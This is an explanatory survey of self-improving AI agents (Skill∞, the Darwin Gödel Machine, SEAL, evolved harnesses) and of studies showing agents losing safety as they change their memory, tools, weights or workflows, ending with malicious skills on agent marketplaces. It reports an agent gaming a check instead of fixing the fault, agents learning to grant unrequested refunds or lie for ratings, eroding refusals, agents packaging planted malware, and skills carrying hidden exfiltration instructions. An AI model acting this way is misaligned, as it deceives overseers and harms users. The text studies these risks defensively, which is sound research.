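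The agents that wrote skills just before a task had no tests, reference solutions or trial runs to learn from, so the gap between 42.9% and 60.7% reflects more than the quality of the writing. The original meta-skill reached 55.9%, so 13 of the 17.8 points came before the optimiser had improved its own procedure. The first version of SkillsBench concluded that effective skills require human expertise. Skill∞ is good evidence against that as a general rule, but its optimiser relied on tests and solutions that somebody had to provide.

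Those requirements limit where the method is useful. To develop the invoice skill this way, the office would need practice invoices with known totals and a program to check the spreadsheet. Optimising one skill took an average of 8.7 million input tokens, most of them cached, so optimisation makes sense only for work that comes up often. The office might also have to repeat the process when its tools change. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review the finished skills, because they contain scripts that an agent may run without asking for approval.

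Skill∞ doesn't change the model or the harness, so a better procedure can't help where the agent's underlying software is the obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine also allows changes to that software.

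## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that rewrites its own code

A better skill helps little if the problem is in the harness, such as an editor that can only overwrite whole files. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from May 2025, is a coding agent that changes its own harness and tests each new version on programming tasks. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and from 14% to 31% on another, without any change to the model's weights. Systems from 2026 improve harnesses in similar ways, and some of their gains carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

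### Proof before change

The name refers to an older idea. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function such as

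$$u(s,\mathit{Env})=\mathbb E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,\mathit{Env}\right].$$

This is the expected total reward $r$ from now ($t$) until the end of the machine's life ($T$), given the machine's state $s$ and the state of the environment.

The proof searcher tries pairs of candidate programs and proofs until it proves that switching to a candidate now has higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then runs the new program, which may replace even the proof searcher. Leaving the code as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine switches only if waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each switch is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial proof search.

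Some proofs should be easy. If a change doubles the speed of a routine in the proof searcher, the machine only has to show that the change will save more time over the machine's lifetime than the short time it takes to make. But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms, and the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove beneficial. A real machine would also miss improvements whose proofs take too much time or memory.

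In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that such proofs are impossible in practice for agents built on language models, because whether a new tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task. A testing tool that suits one set-up may confuse the agent in another. They therefore replace the proof with an experiment.

### The loop

DGM starts with one agent, which has a shell and a simple editor that can view or overwrite whole files. In the SWE-bench experiment, this agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most changes to DGM's harness, like the tools that Live-SWE-agent adds to its shell, make the agent more reliable without giving it fundamentally new capabilities.

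The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks parents at random, giving agent $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's benchmark score and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that scores 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, about twice that of a childless agent that scores 20%.

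A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed, along with the benchmark's hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement, written as a software issue. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.

The child first attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest SWE-bench agents attempt 200 in total. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, about 41 of the 80 children qualified.

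Keeping weaker agents can lead to better ones later. The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Other changes helped more directly, such as an editor that replaces a chosen piece of text and a workflow that makes several attempts and has a model select the best one.

DGM can't change the model's weights or the rules for the archive and for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could rewrite its own training script, but they didn't try this because of the computing power it would take.

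### Gains and ablations

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its features:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

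Polyglot contains programming tasks in several languages. On the full benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The final score is lower than the 38.0% measured on a subset of 50 tasks, which is unsurprising because the agent that scores best on 50 tasks is likely to have been a little lucky. The SWE-bench score may be somewhat high for the same reason, since it also comes from a subset of at most 200 tasks.

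The archive mattered most, because without it a bad change became the starting point for the next one and the system made almost no progress. A system in which the original agent made every change still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents make the later changes, which is self-improvement in the strict sense, added another 11.

These comparisons don't hold cost constant. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each of the two main ablations cost about $10,000. Some of the 11 points could therefore come from the extra spending. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method seems fairly stable.

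Testing accounts for much of the cost. Evaluating one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, so testing 41 agents costs roughly $14,000. Evaluating one agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5 with o3-mini, the cheaper OpenAI model that Zhang and colleagues used for that benchmark.

The SWE-bench tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which the paper describes as a human-checked set of solvable problems. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that models had seen some of these problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. The absolute scores therefore mean less than they seemed to in 2025. The improvement from 20% to 50% is harder to dismiss because the same frozen model produced both scores, although a better harness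 may help a model use answers it remembers.

### Does the new harness suit other models?

Zhang and colleagues ran the starting harness and the best evolved one with different models from those that had attempted the benchmark tasks during the search (although Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the code changes in the Polyglot search):

| Benchmark and model | Starting harness | Evolved harness |
|---|---|---|
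| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

"Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents" concludes that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results support this, but the Polyglot gains are only about one point. Both Claude models already scored more than 30% on Polyglot with the starting harness, compared with 14.2% for o3-mini, so the Polyglot search may mainly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

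Transfer between benchmarks was also uneven. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score and close to the 30.7% scored by the agent that evolved on Polyglot. That second agent scored only 4.5 points higher than the starting agent on SWE-bench. Agents may learn more from SWE-bench, where they edit several files in a large repository, than from Polyglot, where they write one file from scratch.

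### What a score can miss

In a further experiment, one variant raised its score on a check without correcting the fault that the check was meant to detect. Selection by score allows this because the formula for choosing parents includes the score $\alpha_i$ but not how the agent achieved it. A change that exploits a weakness in the check therefore counts as much as a real improvement that raises the score by the same amount. If the exploit is easier to find, it will probably appear first, and the agent's descendants will inherit it.

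Requiring a proof wouldn't solve this problem, because a Gödel machine proves that a change raises its formal utility, which may differ from what its designers want. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as quickly as possible. In such an environment, the machine might delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

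Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, because such exploits were more common when the agents could see it. They also ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, allowed them to change only their own Python code, and monitored the results. The archive records each agent's ancestry, so people can trace a change and return to an earlier version. In the main experiments, the researchers inspected logs and code changes by hand and found no sign that agents had hard-coded answers to the hidden tests.

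Zhang and colleagues report no harmful or malicious behaviour, but the main scores measure only coding, so selection wouldn't penalise an agent that became less careful in some other respect. The misevolution experiments test for this kind of decline, including after a model trains on its own output. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the evaluation criteria, or giving the system a part that it can't modify and that can halt the rest.

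### SEAL: changing the weights instead

A new harness can't teach a frozen model anything that lasts in its weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, present SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage of text, the model produces a self-edit, such as a list of the passage's implications, and then trains on it:

$$\theta'=\mathrm{SFT}(\theta,\mathrm{SE}).$$

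Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning (training on examples). The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop of reinforcement learning trains the model to write more of the self-edits that lead to good answers.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. They trained the model either on one passage at a time or on 200 together:

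| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage achieved almost nothing, but training on restatements of it helped a lot. For single passages, SEAL beat GPT-4.1 by only about seven of the 974 questions, but even matching it is impressive for such a small model.

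In a separate test with puzzles from an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, a one-billion-parameter model chose how to vary the examples and which training settings to use. Its self-edits led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before reinforcement learning and 0% when the model only saw the examples in its prompt. Zweiger and colleagues had selected the eight puzzles because a good training configuration could solve them, and a configuration designed by people solved all eight.

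SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. As the model learned a series of passages, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined but didn't collapse. An office agent that updated its weights with each new supplier's rules might get the old suppliers' invoices wrong. DGM can return to an old agent in its archive, and SEAL could similarly undo an edit by restoring saved weights, but the model would then lose the new material too.

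*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate that measures the effect of each edit, then rejects the edit or scales it down if it would cause too much forgetting. Each SEAL self-edit still takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate during training, and every passage still needs questions with known answers. Qwen could also use these passages when they were in its prompt, so changing the weights is worthwhile mainly when there is too much material to fit there.

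*Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) combines harness changes and weight changes by alternating between them. With its weights frozen, the model uses its failures to propose changes to its harness. It then trains with the new harness, and the tasks it still can't solve guide the next round of harness changes.

### Successors and unseen tasks

Some successors changed the search. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on clades, each made up of an ancestor and its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure for making modifications.

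*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a harness evolved on Terminal-Bench 2 transferred to SWE-bench Verified and to three other model families. The paper cautions that the step budget and time limits were fitted to GPT-5.4, which makes the results for other models harder to interpret.

In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a 142-line starting harness with Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 5% of held-out bug-fixing tasks, and an evolved one solved 40%. Giving the original harness three attempts per task didn't help, because the context overflowed each time. The evolved harness was also cheaper to run, and the savings covered the cost of the search in fewer than 100 tasks. However, the test set from a different code repository contained only 20 tasks.

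A poor harness is easier to improve than a good one. *TransHarness* (2026) points out that DGM and several later systems began with minimal harnesses, and that some methods select and evaluate harnesses on the same benchmark tasks. It cites a test in which an evolved Python harness still did worse on held-out tasks than OpenCode, a mature coding harness, when both used the same model. A company that already uses a good harness should therefore expect smaller gains than these papers report.

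### The Trinity

*The Trinity* (2026), released in October, reports the broadest of these transfer tests, with 28 training benchmarks and 18 unseen ones. The benchmarks include puzzles, negotiation games, video tasks and robot control. Claude Opus 5 stays frozen throughout.

The system groups tasks by the capabilities they require. For example, ARC-AGI-3 and a maze-running task look different, but both require the agent to track a changing state. A component called Creator builds simplified practice worlds for each group, Explorer attempts them, and Evolver compares the successes with the failures and revises the harness modules. This produces a tree of specialised harnesses. A harness adopts an update from its parent only if the update helps it complete more validation tasks.

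The paper reports average gains of 34 points on the training benchmarks and 26 on the unseen ones. Its detailed results show where these come from:

| Set-up | Training | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 39.06 | 37.45 |
| Starting harness with skills | 58.86 | 48.67 |
| One round of evolution, with skills | 63.80 | 53.53 |
| Four rounds, agent chooses the harness | 71.27 | 60.96 |
| Four rounds, best harness chosen in hindsight | 73.16 | 63.61 |

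The reported gains match the difference between the first row and the last. The last row isn't achievable in ordinary use, because nobody knows in advance which harness will do best on a task. The starting harness in the first row also had no skills, while the evolved harnesses had skills the agent wrote after five practice trials on each benchmark, including the unseen ones. Those skills alone added 11 points on the unseen benchmarks.

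A fairer comparison is between the starting harness with skills and the evolved harnesses when the agent has to choose among them. The gain is then about 12 points on both the training and the unseen benchmarks. The agent also used verified results from earlier unseen tasks to make its choices. Without any such stored experience, it scored 58.27, still almost 10 points above the starting harness with skills. This is good evidence of transfer, though for less than half of the reported gain.

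The simulated worlds seem to contribute more to the score than the tree does. After one round without skills, a tree trained on real tasks scored 42.31 on the unseen benchmarks, slightly below the 42.92 of a single harness trained on all the real tasks. The same tree trained in simulated worlds scored 47.26, but used almost twice as many training tokens.

Two of the unseen benchmarks used physical robots, and success on each rose from 0% to 60% over the four rounds. Every reported rate on the physical robots is a multiple of 20%, which suggests very few attempts. The robots also practised in a simulation of each task before the test, and according to the paper, these results can't separate the effect of the new harness from the effect of the practice.

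## The misevolution experiments: safety losses as agents extend themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding scores didn't measure whether its agents were becoming less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that agents often became less safe after changing their own weights, memory, tools or workflow, even when nobody had tried to corrupt them. A later study with a better control supports the result for memory. The result for tools is harder to interpret because a fresh agent might have made many of the same mistakes.

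### What counts as misevolution

Shao and colleagues describe an agent as four components that can change, $\theta=(\mathcal M,\mathit{mem},\mathcal T,\mathcal W)$. These are its model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps by which it drafts, checks and combines answers). After task $i$, the agent has a record of its actions, $\tau_i$, and some feedback, $r_i$, which may come from the environment or from its own critique. An update rule $f$ then produces the next version:

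$$\theta_{i+1}=f(\theta_i,\tau_i,r_i).$$

Designers look for the rule that gives the highest total utility, $\max_f\sum_i u(\tau_i,r_i)$, and $u$ typically measures task performance. An update that makes the agent more effective but less cautious therefore counts as an improvement, unless $u$ also measures caution.

Four features are supposed to distinguish misevolution, the harmful kind of change, from attacks on a fixed model and from deliberate fine-tuning. It emerges over time, so a safety test at launch can miss it. The agent can create the weakness itself, without an attacker. Developers have little control over the data, because the agent generates it while working. Finally, a fault can enter through any of the four components.

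Not every experiment in the paper has all of these features. In one, the researchers planted malicious code for the agent to find, and the agent hadn't learned anything beforehand.

### Tools that agents write and reuse

A tool that works correctly in one task can be dangerous in the next. To test this, Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each covering a different type of software vulnerability. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, which it could save. The second was similar, but an insecure tool could do damage.

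In one pair, the agent has to extract an archive. An archive stores a path for each file, and a simple extractor writes each file to its path. These paths normally stay inside the folder the user chose, but an attacker can include one that leads outside it, so that extracting the archive overwrites a file elsewhere on the computer. A safe extractor checks where each file would end up and rejects any that would fall outside the folder. An extractor without this check handles ordinary archives correctly, so the first task would not show the agent that its new tool is unsafe.

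A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether the second task went unsafely. It also decided whether the fault was in the stored tool or in how the agent had used a sound one:

| Model | Unsafe overall | Flawed tool | Sound tool, unsafe use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 48% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 28% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 24% | 32% |
| Average of all eight models | 65.5% | 34.5% | 31.0% |

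The paper's introduction gives the unsafe rate as "over 76%", but 76% (19 of 25 cases) is the highest result. Each case accounts for four percentage points, so most of the differences between models amount to a few cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged its own work, and it did better than the next models by one case.

The set-up may have encouraged carelessness. The agent's instructions promised a reward for creating helpful tools and $1,000,000 for solving the task. They told the agent to verify a tool's arguments before calling it but didn't mention security.

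Shao and colleagues also wrote five less technical cases, in which the tool works as intended but doesn't suit the new context. In one, an agent shares an event poster through a public link, and then has to share a draft financial report with the company's board. In another, it writes a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer data and reuses it on medical records. The tool leaves in each patient's age and postcode, which together can identify someone.

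### Would an agent starting afresh have done better?

The average of 65.5% is $p_1$, the rate at which agents with stored tools act unsafely. Attributing these outcomes to evolution also requires $p_0$, the rate when an agent gets only the second task and has no stored tools. Evolution accounts for only the difference, $p_1-p_0$.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the 25 cases on 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They report an unsafe rate of zero for every model before self-evolution, and between 24% and 56% afterwards. The zero rates don't supply the missing baseline, because the study counts a case as unsafe only if the agent reuses a stored tool. An agent without stored tools would therefore score zero however insecure its code was.

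The results show that the problem persists in newer models, with an average of 43%. They aren't an independent replication, though, because both studies come largely from Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several authors.

Evidence about newly written tools suggests that $p_0$ is well above zero. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) examined tools that models had written to detect unsafe behaviour. On average, more than 20% of the new tools from DeepSeek and GPT-4o had vulnerabilities before any agent reused them, and the share reached 50% for GPT-4o on tasks involving connected devices. The tasks and judging differ from those in the misevolution study, so subtracting one study's rate from the other's would be meaningless.

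The effect of reuse probably varies between cases. In the archive pair, the second request sounds as harmless as the first, so an agent writing a new extractor would have no more reason than before to add the check. With the medical records, an agent starting afresh would see columns for age and postcode and might realise they could identify a patient. A ready-made tool makes it easier to skip that step.

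Keeping a tool also changes how often its faults recur. Suppose an agent needs an extractor 100 times, and each one it writes has a 35% chance of being insecure. If it writes a new one every time, about 35 uses will be insecure. If it writes one and keeps it, there is a 65% chance that no use will be insecure and a 35% chance that all 100 will. The expected number of insecure uses is the same, but a reviewer has only one program to inspect if the agent keeps its tool.

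*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, is more pessimistic about libraries. It argues that tool evolution almost never removes a capability, so a dangerous tool that proves useful will stay, and it calls this an irreversible ratchet. AutoTailor fits this description because it never removes a tool the agent has used. But "irreversible" is an overstatement, because people can delete a tool or restore an earlier version of the library.

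### Adopting code from outside

An agent can also extend itself with somebody else's code. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects to create 371 altered samples, then asked agents to package each one as an MCP tool. Of the six models tested, Qwen3-235B refused the most samples, 27 (7.28%), while GPT-4o refused one.

The instructions made refusal less likely because they told the agent to rely mainly on the project's readme file and to use the code only for reference and checking. When the researchers instead told agents to assess the project's safety and refuse to package it if it was unsafe, Qwen3-235B's refusal rate rose to 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 2.70% to 68.5%. These models could evidently recognise many of the dangerous projects when told to check. But every sample contained malicious code, so the test doesn't measure how often the new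 instruction would make an agent reject a safe project.

Liu and colleagues found that newer models were only slightly more careful by default, going ahead with 82% to 95% of the samples. Adding a safety reminder cut that rate from 86.2% to 3.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 95.0% to 2.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 88.2% to 86.8% for Kimi K2.

A new agent would have faced the same difficulty, because nothing in this test depends on earlier experience. The results are a good reason to be careful about letting agents install software, but they provide little evidence about whether agents get worse as they evolve.

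### Memories of success

The evidence for a real decline is stronger when agents accumulate memories. Shao and colleagues gave SE-Agent, a coding agent, three rounds of practice on 50 software issues, from which it distilled strategies for later use. The weights of its model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, didn't change. Its refusal rate on 160 requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% before the practice to 54.4% with the strategies in its prompt.

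The share of requests that counted as successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, presumably because much of the code was incomplete or irrelevant. The prompt also changed. Before the practice, it described only a helpful coding assistant, but afterwards it told the agent to learn from successful tasks to help it complete the current one. Some of the fall in refusals may therefore come from the encouragement to finish the task.

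A second experiment tested whether agents would copy past successes that had harmed someone. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw a new request and memories of three earlier successes and three failures. A service agent whose refunds had earned high ratings offered refunds that customers hadn't asked for. A medical agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models gave an unsafe answer.

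Liu and colleagues repeated this comparison with the 11 newer models. They also tried a warning in the prompt. The average unsafe rates were:

| Field | No memories | Memories | Memories and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

This baseline matters because an agent without memories can still give an unsafe answer. The memories clearly made most of the models worse, although in sales those models were already unsafe about half the time without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers under any condition, so a misleading record doesn't always mislead an agent. The warning helped unevenly. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers fell from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service.

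The researchers designed these memories, so the cases show how agents respond to a bad record but not how often they would build one. Shao and colleagues therefore let an agent gather its own memories over 100 rounds of simulated customer service, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its unsafe rate was stable until round 60 and then jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with high ratings.

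The results of tests like this depend heavily on the simulated customers. One customer in the paper's appendix gives a high score only if the salesperson lies about what a drone can do, so an agent that learns to lie to this customer has learned what the feedback rewards. Real customers may also like unnecessary refunds, but they are unlikely to reward dishonesty so consistently.

### Harmless experience and a control for length

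A separate team, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), avoided this problem in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* by letting agents gather experience only from harmless tasks. They tested seven models on harmful requests in a browser or a simulated home, before and after the agents had built up their memories. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 model-benchmark comparisons. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the increases ranged from 6 to 14 percentage points.

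Longer prompts can make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues also replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length:

| Test and model | No memories | Memories | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Browser, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| Home, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
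| Home, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |

The extra text had little effect or lowered the rate, so the increase comes from what the memories contain. Retrieving more memories at once also made GPT-4o less safe. In the home, the rate rose early, then levelled off and did not fall back. An organisation that tests an agent only before deployment could miss most of this increase, but a second test soon after deployment might catch it.

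Zhao and colleagues examined the cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most, the memories encouraged the agent to act by supplying either a general routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside, or an action that is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. In others, the memories mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. These formatting cases made up 38.9% of Claude's cases in the home but only 9.1% in the browser. Some of the measured loss of safety, though no less dangerous, is therefore the result of greater competence.

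Experience can also make an agent safer. Liu and colleagues let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could rewrite the file containing their core instructions. The researchers then gave four models the file that one agent had produced and tried to manipulate them with instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often on every model. On Qwen3-32B, for instance, the success rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. A third of the network's 100 most popular posts discussed safety awareness, which probably explains the improvement. The test used only 30 attacks, however, and on two of the models only one fewer attack succeeded.

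### Self-training and workflow optimisation

Retraining a model on its own output can change its behaviour even when the output contains nothing harmful. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

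The loss was larger where the harmful request resembled the training. On requests for malicious code, one coding model's refusal rate fell from 31.3% to 0.6%, and the other's fell from 32.5% to 5.0%. Practice at solving coding problems may have made the models more likely to treat any request for code as another problem to solve.

The misevolution experiments also included SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising increasingly difficult tasks. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of cases before training and 55.3% afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell on tests meant to keep bots out. These category figures are based on few cases.

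Workflow optimisation changes how software uses a model without changing the model itself. Over 20 rounds, a system called AFlow searched for a workflow that would raise Qwen2.5-72B's coding score. The original workflow generated one answer, while the new one generated three and added a step to combine them or choose one. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

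The selection step alone could produce much of this fall. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, the attempts are independent, and the selector always prefers an answer that contains code, then the system refuses only when all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3\approx 0.048.$$

This is close to the observed 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, especially at the low temperature used here, so the true effect of selection is probably smaller. But the calculation shows that selection, a reasonable way to get better code, can remove refusals without making the model more likely to help with malware on any given attempt. The selector also chose a more detailed malicious program over one that only printed messages.

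### Partial repairs

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for each of these three kinds of decline. After self-training, they gave a model a short course of further safety training. They told the agent with memories to treat them as references and not as rules, and they told the workflow's selector to pay attention to safety. None of the remedies restored the original level:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
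|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety training recovered nearly three-quarters of the loss, but that loss was only 18 requests out of 400. The instructions recovered about a quarter of much larger losses. In the 40 cases with misleading memories, telling agents to treat the memories as references reduced unsafe answers from 71.8% to 51.4% on average.

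For tools that agents write themselves, Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities and having a model check it again when an agent reuses it in a new context. They didn't test this, but using both checks would be a sensible response to their results, since a scan might catch the flawed extractor but couldn't tell that a working tool for customer data is wrong for medical records. They also recommend isolating the code that agents write, logging every change, and preparing a tested way to return to an earlier version.

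Zhao and colleagues added examples of refusals to the agent's memory. This largely prevented the increase in harmful actions, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), which studies agents that save unsafe successes as reusable skills, reports a better compromise. Its method, SafeEvolve, blocks the spread of such skills, and a variant keeps the agent nearly as useful as one that evolves without protection.

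### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) that systems that keep inventing new things are harder to control than ordinary optimisers, because designers influence the results only indirectly. The trade-off between an agent's usefulness and its safety resembles this older argument. Clune later co-wrote the paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine.

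Their argument separates three levels: the ideal objective, which is what the designer wants, including safety; the explicit incentives, which are what the search rewards; and the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents pursue. For example, biological evolution rewards survival and reproduction, which led to human hunger and sexual desire, but people can now overeat or use birth control. In ordinary machine learning, the designer at least tries to write the ideal objective into the explicit incentives. In open-ended search, those incentives are often a guess about what conditions will eventually lead to something valuable, so there are more places for the result to diverge from what the designer wanted.

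Restricting the search can also slow progress. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a new technology. One lets scientists study and publish anything, including more effective weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what they may study and share, which makes it safer but probably much slower. The Darwin Gödel Machine made almost no progress when it kept only its latest working agent, which gives some idea of how much a restriction can slow the search, although that restriction wasn't intended for safety.

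Ecoffet and colleagues' evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape the products of an open-ended process afterwards. But the cane toads that people released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations and leave open whether designers can resolve the tension.

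*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accepts and extends the argument. It points out that a constraint that works early on may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it. It also argues that aligning such systems is a distinct problem, because their objectives can change over time and nobody specifies them explicitly.

The misevolution experiments support the need for repeated checks, but they don't show that creativity causes the safety losses. AFlow ran a highly directed search for a higher score on a fixed coding test, and it still produced a system that refused less. A narrower objective wouldn't have helped, because the objective didn't include refusals.

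Ecoffet and colleagues also point out that departing from the incentives can be good. People care about justice and art, which evolution never rewarded directly. The refund agent, by contrast, followed its ratings too closely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave safe answers when the record of past successes favoured unsafe ones, a departure a designer would want. Whether to allow an agent this freedom depends on how good its judgement is when it ignores the feedback.

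One proposed experiment would help explain the sudden change at round 60. It involves running an open-ended system for a while, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. Researchers could restart the customer-service agent from round 50 many times to find out whether nearly every copy learns to give unnecessary refunds or whether the original run was a rare case.

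## Malicious skills on public marketplaces

In the misevolution experiments, researchers planted malicious code, and most agents packaged it as a tool without objecting. On public skill marketplaces, the malicious code comes from real attackers. In early 2026, security companies found hundreds of malicious skills on one marketplace. In July, an attacker on another marketplace turned a set of harmless skills malicious after people had begun installing them. Marketplaces now scan for malicious skills but still miss some, so users also need to limit what an installed skill can do.

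### How a skill differs from a software package

Anyone can also publish ordinary software packages on public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. Attackers have long used these registries to spread malware, and they now reuse the same code in skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) describes a supposed calculator skill that contained essentially the same hidden program as an earlier malicious package, with a new address for the attacker.

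The main difference is that a skill also gives the agent instructions in plain language. For example, a stranger's version of the invoice skill could include the rule "Send a copy of every invoice to this address". The skill would need no malicious code, because the office agent already has `send_email`. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a skill has all of the agent's authority, so installing one can give its author complete control over the agent's identity.

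*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) examined 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 harmful features. Of these, 84.2% were in instruction files and 8.5% were in scripts. But only 209 of the 632 were attempts to manipulate or deceive the agent through language, so much of the harmful content in the instruction files must have been something else, such as commands to run.

A malicious package usually runs its code when somebody installs or imports it, whereas an agent follows a skill in the middle of a task. Guo and colleagues point out that a harmful step can then look like part of the task. For example, collecting passwords can look like setting up a login.

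### ClawHavoc

ClawHub is a marketplace for users of OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI assistant (The Hacker News, 2026). OpenSourceMalware counted 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January 2026 and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. At about the same time, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

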